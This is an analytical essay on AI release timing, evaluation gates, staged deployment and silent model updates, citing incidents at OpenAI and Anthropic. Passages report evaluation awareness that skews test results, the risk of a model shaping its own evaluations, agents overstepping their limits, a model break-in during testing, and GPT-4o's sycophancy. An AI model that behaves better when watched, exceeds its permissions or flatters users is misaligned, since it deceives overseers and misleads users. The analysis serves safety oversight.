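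A company that makes only the first kind of assessment can finish well within a week. The Forum considers this sufficient for models that are only slightly better than their predecessors. That is reasonable for a single step, but if staff compare each model only with the one before, ten small improvements can add up to a large one that nobody has tested as a whole. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference model would avoid this, but would take more work as the gap between the two widens.

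METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and found that they did no better on its tasks than the best public model, but it ran out of time before it could put a reliable upper limit on what they could do. Small changes to the software through which the models acted had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR might have fixed them and found the models more capable. OpenAI reports in its summary that METR believed its results were underestimates.

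Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. It concluded that it would have to develop new experiments, which would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic published this in the system card, as miclchen notes. Apollo did not report a fault in the model, so its decision is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. The decision does show that one of the planned outside checks produced no result in the time available, and that Anthropic did not require one before release.

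The time that tests need is probably also growing. In April 2025 METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with a 50% success rate. Longer tasks take longer to design, run and check, and evaluators told Axios that bigger tests are becoming prohibitively expensive because they use so much computing power. If the testing window stayed at one week, it would then cover less and less of the necessary work, and slack would fall.

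Hardly anybody discusses the time between the end of testing and the release. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release and gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before. UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release, and SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 two weeks before. In three days, developers can add a filter or restrict a feature, but they are unlikely to retrain a large model and test it again. Findings this late can affect the safeguards and the documentation, but they can change the model itself only if the company postpones the release, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

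### More releases, closer together

Release intervals are easier to establish than testing times because release dates are public. Twenty-nine months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 in its tables. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, so the four later versions arrived within 259 days, or about one every nine weeks.

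The contrast overstates the change, since OpenAI also released GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the intervals between releases still shortened, from 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to seven weeks between GPT-4.5 and o3, though GPT-5 came 16 weeks after o3. Anthropic's intervals shortened too. Claude 3 came out in March 2024, eight months after Claude 2, while Claude Opus 4.5 came eight weeks after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that. These intervals depend on what counts as a new model. A developer that numbers every small improvement will seem faster than one that saves its improvements for a big launch.

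Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of capability, avoids part of this problem by counting only changes in which model ranks first. It found 17 between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. The count covers all developers, so it measures competition more than any one company's schedule. It still indicates how much a delay matters, since four extra weeks of testing would take up more than half the time a typical leading model stays first.

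Frequent releases don't necessarily mean a shorter buffer for each model. A developer could release a model every nine weeks and still spend six months on each if it prepares several at once. The release interval and the buffer can change independently, so a trend in one is weak evidence for a trend in the other.

Frequent releases leave developers less time to apply what they learn from one model to the next. If users need a month to discover a fault and the developer needs another month to understand it, a nine-week interval leaves a few days to correct the successor. If the developer is preparing several models at once, the successor may already be through most of its training. In that case, the successor will have the same fault, and the correction has to wait for the model after that.

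Outside evaluators' workload depends on the pace of releases across the whole industry, not just at one company. METR (2025) lists evaluations of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI over roughly one summer, and METR tested GPT-5 in the same period. Not all of these evaluations had to be finished before a release, but when launches bunch together, the same few specialists have to divide their time among them. In Rudolph and Repenning's simulation, this kind of surge pushed the organisation past its tipping point.

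### Evidence that the buffer has grown

GPT-5 is the best counterexample to the idea that testing time is steadily declining. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual, which, together with better methods, allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models. The access window was also the longest of those with firm dates in miclchen's list. OpenAI gave METR this extra time four months after the complaints about o3, so a company can evidently lengthen testing despite competition.

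Testing during training also adds to the buffer, though the interval between training and release doesn't include that time. If staff find a fault in a checkpoint halfway through, they can change the data or the scoring while training continues. METR argued in its o3 report that tests of a fully trained model can support only limited assurances, and that evaluators should also test during development. On this view, the interval after training is becoming less important as a measure, and a developer might shorten it without losing safety. But this works only for faults that already exist in the checkpoint. Some abilities appear in the last stage of training, as happened with o1-preview's security scores, and the time for finding those has become short if the final round takes days.

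### Staged release

Many models now reach some users long before the official launch. Nearly 200 partners had early access to GPT-5.5 and told OpenAI how it performed in real use. OpenAI's employees used a version that was not yet final. OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches the internet and writes reports, ran on an early version of o3, according to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card is dated 25 February 2025, seven weeks before o3 came out, so the public had used a form of o3 while outsiders were still testing it or had not yet started. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also went to selected customers before any wide release.

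One can see these stages as a longer buffer. A few hundred partners will try things that no tester thought of, and having so few users limits the damage if something goes wrong. The developer can also withdraw the model from partners more easily than from the public. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this reasoning enough to allow testing to continue during a limited deployment, provided that the safeguards are strong enough for whatever the tests may find.

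One can equally see them as an earlier first exposure, since testing may have barely begun when employees or partners start using the model. Which description fits depends on the fault, as the slack formula from the previous section shows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer finishes training on day 0. Employees use the model from day 7, selected customers from day 28 and everyone from day 56. Finding, understanding and correcting a fault takes 35 days in total.

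| The fault can first do harm when the model reaches | Time available | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 7 days | −28 days |
| Selected customers | 28 days | −7 days |
| The general public | 56 days | 21 days |

If the developer had released the model to everyone on day 28, with no earlier use, the slack would have been minus 7 days in all three cases. Staging helps with the fault that needs a large public, such as a weakness that a few malicious users among millions will exploit. It makes no difference to the second fault, and it reduces the slack for the first by three weeks, because employees met that fault on day 7 instead of day 28. Early use may also shorten the time to detect a fault, which the example leaves out. A fault that harms ten employees is also usually less serious than one that harms ten million customers.

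The Forum makes a similar distinction. Misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious concern only after wide deployment, so developers can assess it close to the release. But a model could cause harm before release if it can act on its own or deceive its testers, or if a capable attacker might steal its weights. The Forum adds that being able to reverse a deployment quickly helps with harm that builds up gradually, but not with sudden and severe harm.

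OpenAI employees had to use GPT-5.5 before the company could run one of its tests for misbehaviour, because the test relied partly on records of that use. OpenAI took records of employees' coding work with GPT-5.4 and the unfinished GPT-5.5, let the new model continue from various points in a simulated environment, and had an automated monitor rate the results. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4. Sometimes it acted as if existing work were its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor. Misbehaviour at the second-highest level of severity occurred in 0.01 per cent of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level. These results are reassuring about GPT-5.5, but they came after internal use had begun. OpenAI expects the method to allow such estimates before large internal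 deployments in future.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. No release had taken place by the ordinary definition, and another month between the last test and the launch would not have prevented the break-in, since the harm came from the test itself. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported, because a capable and misaligned model could already do damage in training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training.

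## Do automated evaluation gates add a buffer or remove one?

Testing a model during training, as some evaluators propose, is practical only if most of the testing is automated. Developers use automated evaluation gates for this. A gate can find in hours a fault that people would need weeks to find, which leaves more time to correct it. But a developer who trusts the gate may cut those weeks from the schedule, and then nobody has time to come across faults the tests don't cover.

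The training program saves a checkpoint, software runs a fixed set of tests on it, and staff compare the scores with thresholds they chose beforehand. If the scores are on the safe side, the model proceeds; otherwise, people examine it. A model passes a test for dangerous abilities by doing badly, so it will also pass if it is capable of more but performs badly on the test.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to test

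OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These abilities fall into three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests for them in two ways. Scalable Evaluations run automatically and measure a proxy for the dangerous ability, such as answers to questions about laboratory work. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous. OpenAI then uses slower tests, called Deep Dives, to check the automated results. These include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders.

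Before the tests, staff try to bring out everything the model can do. They use its strongest settings and the best software available for running it, and may need a separate version that almost never refuses requests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, decide that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a Deep Dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

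A good score therefore doesn't release a model automatically, and people can still object. But when the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may skip the slower studies. How much its review adds depends on how often it investigates further even when the scores are reassuring.

OpenAI also has to decide which models go through the gate. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, but its examples of models to test include smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Someone has to notice such an increase before the rule applies, so in practice a quick informal check comes before the formal one.

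Anthropic's earlier policy required new evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) reports that the delay let staff improve how they drew out the model's abilities and made the evaluations better. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The late round is small but direct evidence that testers can make good use of extra days.

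Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the policy, says that if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must also publish a discussion of how this changes the risks. Because this requirement depends on a judgement about the new model's ability, a test that underrates the model could also prevent this further analysis.

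METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine set out when or how often they evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Only seven say they intend to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it, so a low score at the other five is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

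### What happens to the time that gates save

The Frontier Model Forum notes that quick automated tests often don't fully show what a model can do, and that slower expert studies provide better evidence of real risk. The main argument for automated gates is that developers can run them far more often than they can convene experts.

Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the benefit. The company tested several checkpoints, some with safety training and some without, as well as the final release candidate. Some checkpoints did better on weapons-related tests and others on computer security or autonomous work. Anthropic counted the highest score any checkpoint reached in each area. Testing only at the end would have given a lower, less cautious estimate.

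Automation can also replace some of the work people do to find weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for finding them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reached the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself. The system also searched for a known kind of weakness in a known filter, which is easier to automate than noticing an unexpected problem.

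The slack formula shows how gates can help with one fault and make another worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 56 days between the end of training and the release. Without a gate, people find either of two faults after 35 days and need another 14 to understand and correct it. The developer then adds a gate that finds one of the faults in a day, but nobody has thought of a test for the other.

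| Slack in days | 56 days, no gate | 56 days with gate | 28 days with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that the gate covers | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Fault that nobody foresaw | 7 | 7 | −21 |

The gate does no harm while the schedule stays the same. If the developer halves the schedule, the fault that the gate covers still has more slack than before, and the company will record faults found early and corrected in time. But the unforeseen fault will then reach users three weeks before the correction is ready. A developer could avoid this by having the staff freed by the gate look for unforeseen faults, which might shorten the 35 days.

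In 2025 OpenAI meant to use much of the saved time for faster releases, and it built its automated tests to fit a schedule that was already faster. It gave more frequent deployment as a reason for needing tests that scale, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence".

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before public release. The first review adds time before internal use, which the usual tests before a public launch do not. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases, and it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused the general release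 of new advanced models the same month (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### What a passing score leaves open

Like other designed-in buffers, evaluation gates protect mainly against faults that somebody foresaw. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed its tests. Idle weeks between training and release were less likely to reveal any particular fault, but they could reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for.

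*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Similarly, when a model passes its tests and causes no trouble, developers may take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters they study because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure, so the paper doesn't estimate how many faults today's gates miss.

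A passing score also doesn't prove that a model is below a danger threshold. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on ability, since users may later find better ways to get results from the model. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a safety decision needs an upper bound. If the danger threshold is 60 points and a model scores 40, its real ability might be 50, which would be safe, or 70, which would not. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, and its efforts to draw out a model's full ability should narrow the gap between measured and real ability. But the gap can be large. On one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental software around it as with the standard version.

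A test also stops being useful once models do too well on it. Opus 4.6 solved roughly 100 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of computer security exercises, with 30 attempts at each. On CyberGym, another security test, it succeeded 66 per cent of the time with one attempt. Despite the lower CyberGym score, Anthropic considered all its current security tests saturated and wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress. Its staff had also seen abilities in the model that the tests didn't capture.

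When a model scores too high for tests to rule out a dangerous capability, people have to judge instead. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It can rule this out if a model's test scores are low enough, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software around it. Anthropic also prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage, as if the model might have crossed the threshold, and published it five days after the release.

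That was more careful than trusting the scores, but sixteen colleagues' opinions are weak evidence about a model their employer wants to release. The episode also shows that a gate can stop saving time. If every new model scores above the old thresholds, each one needs the slow assessment, and a schedule that allows only for the fast one is too short.

Developers can write harder tests, but these are expensive. The head of EquiStamp, which builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a security test based on serious unpublished flaws. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had written the test.

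Frequent testing creates work for people as well. If a gate has 40 tests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per checkpoint is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. Staff who test a checkpoint every day would have a false alarm to investigate roughly every third day. They could raise the thresholds to get fewer alarms, but would then miss more real faults. In a busy week before a launch, these alarms are the kind of interruption that piles up in Rudolph and Repenning's model.

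OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a better example of a gate leading to further work. OpenAI first judged that the model might have reached the Critical level in computer security, the higher of its two danger levels. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, staff then gathered more evidence and ran further tests before confirming in September 2026 that it had. Because OpenAI treated the early result as a reason to look more closely, it had time to prepare safeguards.

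### When several gates fail together

A second gate may catch a fault that the first misses, but how much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several protections at once. At Three Mile Island, for example, closed valves blocked the flow from the emergency pumps.

Suppose each gate misses 20 per cent of faults. Two gates together miss 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) if they fail independently, but still miss 20 per cent if they fail on the same cases. Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes that no gate can detect 100 out of 1,000 faults, and that each gate independently misses one in nine of the other 900.

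| Faults missed out of 1,000 | One gate | Two gates | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates are independent | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Half of each gate's misses are shared | 200 | 111 | 101 |
| Gates fail on the same cases | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the middle row, a developer who assumed that the gates failed independently would expect eight faults to get past all three, but 101 do. The third gate catches only ten more faults, and adding more gates of this kind could never bring the number missed below 100. Removing one shared weakness would therefore help more than adding several gates.

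Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, may be such a weakness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every test it recognises will give too favourable a result. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and work out when someone is evaluating them, so evaluators have to guess how the models would behave unobserved.

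Anthropic tried to measure the effect in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card by the blogger thezvi. The model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this in its answers. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not distorting the results much, but added "yet". Anthropic still considered the problem open six months later, in August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

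Running more tests does not correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks. It recognises half of its tests, and misbehaves in 0.2 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The measured rate will be 0.6 per cent. Running a hundred times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 1 per cent. Tests that use records of real work, like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5, may be harder to recognise and so reduce the error.

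Gates can also share a weakness if the same model helps to build or grade them. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 system card that staff under time pressure used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. It also warns that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

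Anthropic did not think the risk was significant, because it considered its usual training unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that Anthropic admits the circularity without resolving it. This is a fair criticism of relying on the lack of evidence, since some of that evidence would have had to come from tests that the model helped to repair. It applies less to the argument about training, which Anthropic could also support with its experience of earlier models.

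A model that helps evaluate itself can repeat its own mistakes in the evaluation, even if it has no hidden goals. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking the user. If training has led a model to treat such actions as normal, it may also rate them as normal when it analyses the test results. Anthropic did catch this fault, and a second team had also reviewed the assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. But the first part of *Claude Opus 4.6* criticises the system card for consisting mostly of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. In August, Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its risk report. Such a review may point out weak arguments, but it can't count as an independent opinion.

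Time pressure thus also couples the model more tightly to its tests. Staff who are short of time let the model do more of the work, and the model and its tests then share more weaknesses. The schedule may look as safe as before because it has the same number of gates and days.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. A sandbox restricts what a model can reach, regardless of how the model behaves. Monitoring often depends on the model, because OpenAI's monitors work better when the model writes out its intentions in its reasoning. Two monitors that read the same incomplete reasoning could easily miss the same problem.

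Outside assessors can make the checks more independent. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, much longer than the access windows of recent years. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo's team will work partly from OpenAI's training data and monitoring records, so a gap in those could mislead both organisations.

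## What happens when models in use are changed often and without notice?

Outside assessors' findings apply to the version of a model they examined, but the developer can keep changing the model after release without changing its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A change made without notice to users is a silent update. A company whose product uses the model can test the product before a change if it knows about the change in advance, but otherwise it may learn from its customers that something has gone wrong.

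### What can change under the same name

A product's answers can change while the model's weights stay the same, because they also depend on the instructions and software around the model. The product adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and most users never see. Other software decides how much of the earlier conversation to pass on and how long the model may reason before it answers. A router then sends the request to one of many servers and, in some products, to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. On the server, more software runs the network and picks each next word from a list of probabilities.

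Companies that build products on a model can protect themselves against some of these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic offer dated versions, whose weights stay fixed, as well as general names that point to the newest version. A company that pins its product to a dated version decides when to move to the next one, while all the companies that use a general name get the new version on the day the developer switches.

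Suppose a hospital needs ten days to check whether its transcription tool still works with a new model. If the tool uses a pinned version, the hospital can finish the checks before switching. If it uses the general name, doctors will have used the new model on patient notes for ten days before the hospital knows whether it is safe. The general name thus ties the hospital's schedule to the developer's (time coupling) and ties the hospital to everyone else who depends on the same model (structural coupling).

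Pinning a model version keeps the weights the same, but the servers and the software running on them can still change. Developers eventually retire old versions, and customers who stay on one avoid the new version's faults but also miss its corrections. People who use a model through an app usually can't pin a version.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was the first well-known measurement of how a model changed while keeping the same name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put extra text around its code. A person could have deleted that text in seconds, but a program that ran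 the answers automatically would have failed. The figures are therefore better evidence that the model changed than that it got worse. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI still offered both dated versions. The most detailed evidence since then comes from developers' own reports on updates that went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. A second, longer account, published on 2 May, explained how the fault had reached users.

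In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals that score different qualities of an answer, such as correctness or safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed. If the assessment is right, the fault arose from an interaction between the changes, as in Perrow's system accidents, and testing them separately could not have revealed it.

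The combined update went through four kinds of check:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured deception and false claims, but mainly to follow progress over time, so a bad result would not normally have stopped a launch.
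- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

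The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. Such trials compare versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user, so the trial could miss faults caused by the training. The expert testers, whose judgement didn't depend on the ratings, were the ones who noticed that something was off.

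After the launch, OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI needed about three days to detect the fault and almost two more to remove it. It could act this quickly because the previous version was still available, which is one of Perrow's marks of loose coupling. But the update had reached everyone before OpenAI knew it was faulty.

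OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let users opt in to testing some updates early and give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. An announcement would have told users who noticed a change in the model's manner what had caused it, though it would not have prevented the sycophancy.

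### Faults in the software around the model

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers even though their weights had not changed. The company traced this to three faults in the software and servers that run the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts, and the router sent some ordinary requests to them by mistake. At first, this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how work was spread across servers unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one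 message misrouted. The router also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. The third appeared after engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024, when they found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and took the workaround out. But it had also been hiding a deeper fault in a program that quickly finds the most probable words. That program now sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers could not have predicted the effect of removing the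 workaround because they did not know everything it did.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a correction for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 18 September, the correction reached the last of the cloud services that offer Claude. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes status notices from early September in which Anthropic said that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests. That was true for the month but did not show how high the share rose in the worst hour. The incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), did not list another Claude model, Opus 3, among those affected by the second issue until 12 September, eight days after Anthropic had reversed the change to word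 selection for a third model, Haiku 3.5.

Anthropic had run tests and deployed changes to small groups of users first, as is common in the industry. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to the servers. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

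Seven months later, Anthropic was again investigating complaints about Claude's answers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in spring 2026, traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. A message in the program explained the change, and users could raise the effort again. Anthropic also made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic's decision still determined what most users got. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

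The second change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once per session if the user had been away for more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the program delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. It became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, and an internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

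The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one measure.

| Change | What changed | Days from first deployment to correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | About 5 |
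| Misrouted requests, August 2025 | Routing | 30, and up to 44 on one cloud service |
| Stray characters, August 2025 | Serving software | 8 |
| Word selection, August 2025 | Serving software | About 9 for Haiku 3.5, about 17 for Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | Default setting | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Handling of the conversation | 15 |
| Shorter answers, April 2026 | System prompt | 4 |

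Only the first change affected the weights, so pinning a dated version would have protected customers from that one but not from the faults of August 2025. The three problems in 2026 were in Anthropic's own products, so they did not affect companies that used Claude directly through its programming interface. The table shows how long faults can last at two companies that investigated them and published the results. It omits faults that users never noticed, and most updates probably caused no problems worth reporting.

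Anthropic responded in 2026 by requiring any change that might make Claude less capable to go through a soak period, in which staff monitor it before it spreads, and then a gradual rollout. Anthropic will also test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly and have more of its staff use the exact version that the public gets.

### The case for small, frequent updates

Many software engineers would object that frequent changes make a system safer, provided that each one is small and easy to undo. If a team changes one thing and errors jump, it knows where to look and loses little by going back. Changes saved up for three months and released together may interact, and rolling them back removes the good ones along with the bad. The GPT-4o update partly supports this view. If OpenAI had released its changes one at a time, it would have had a better chance of seeing which one led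 to the problem, although the ratings might still have hidden it for a while.

The argument depends on the team noticing a fault before it makes many more changes. A team that updates every week and detects faults within three days has only one update to investigate. If detection takes 30 days, about four more updates will have gone out, and any of them may have added another fault. Anthropic was in this position in August 2025, when the number of changes in effect at once was a bigger problem than the size of each one.

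For years the main evidence in favour of frequent updates came from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software teams. It tracks how often teams deploy changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes fail and how quickly teams recover. Its best-known finding was that the top teams could deploy hundreds of times a day and still have lower failure rates than other teams. This was a correlation, and skilled teams may simply be better at both deploying often and avoiding failures. But it was enough to refute the idea that teams must give up reliability to release faster.

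The current findings are less encouraging. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on interviews and a survey from June and July 2025, which had about 5,000 respondents. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), 90 per cent of respondents used AI in their jobs, for a median of two hours a day. Teams that used more AI delivered more software, whereas in 2024 AI use had been associated with lower output. In both years, more AI use was associated with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were relative and not huge.

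DORA now also measures rework, the share of deployments that are unplanned fixes. In 2025, as RedMonk notes, it stopped ranking teams from low to elite and instead sorted them into seven types based on eight measures, including burnout and friction as well as speed and stability. The 2025 report therefore has no direct equivalent of the earlier comparison between elite teams and the rest.

These results show that teams can become faster without becoming more stable, but not that frequent deployment causes failures. DORA describes AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, so a team with good tests may benefit from it while a team with poor tests ships more faults.

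Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, an opinion piece, cites worse results from a 2026 report by the software company Faros AI on about 22,000 developers over two years. The chance that a merged change would cause an incident in a live system more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3 per cent. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has an interest in such findings, and the exact increase in incidents is hard to rely on without seeing how the company defines an incident. Still, the lack of review is a plausible cause of the increase.

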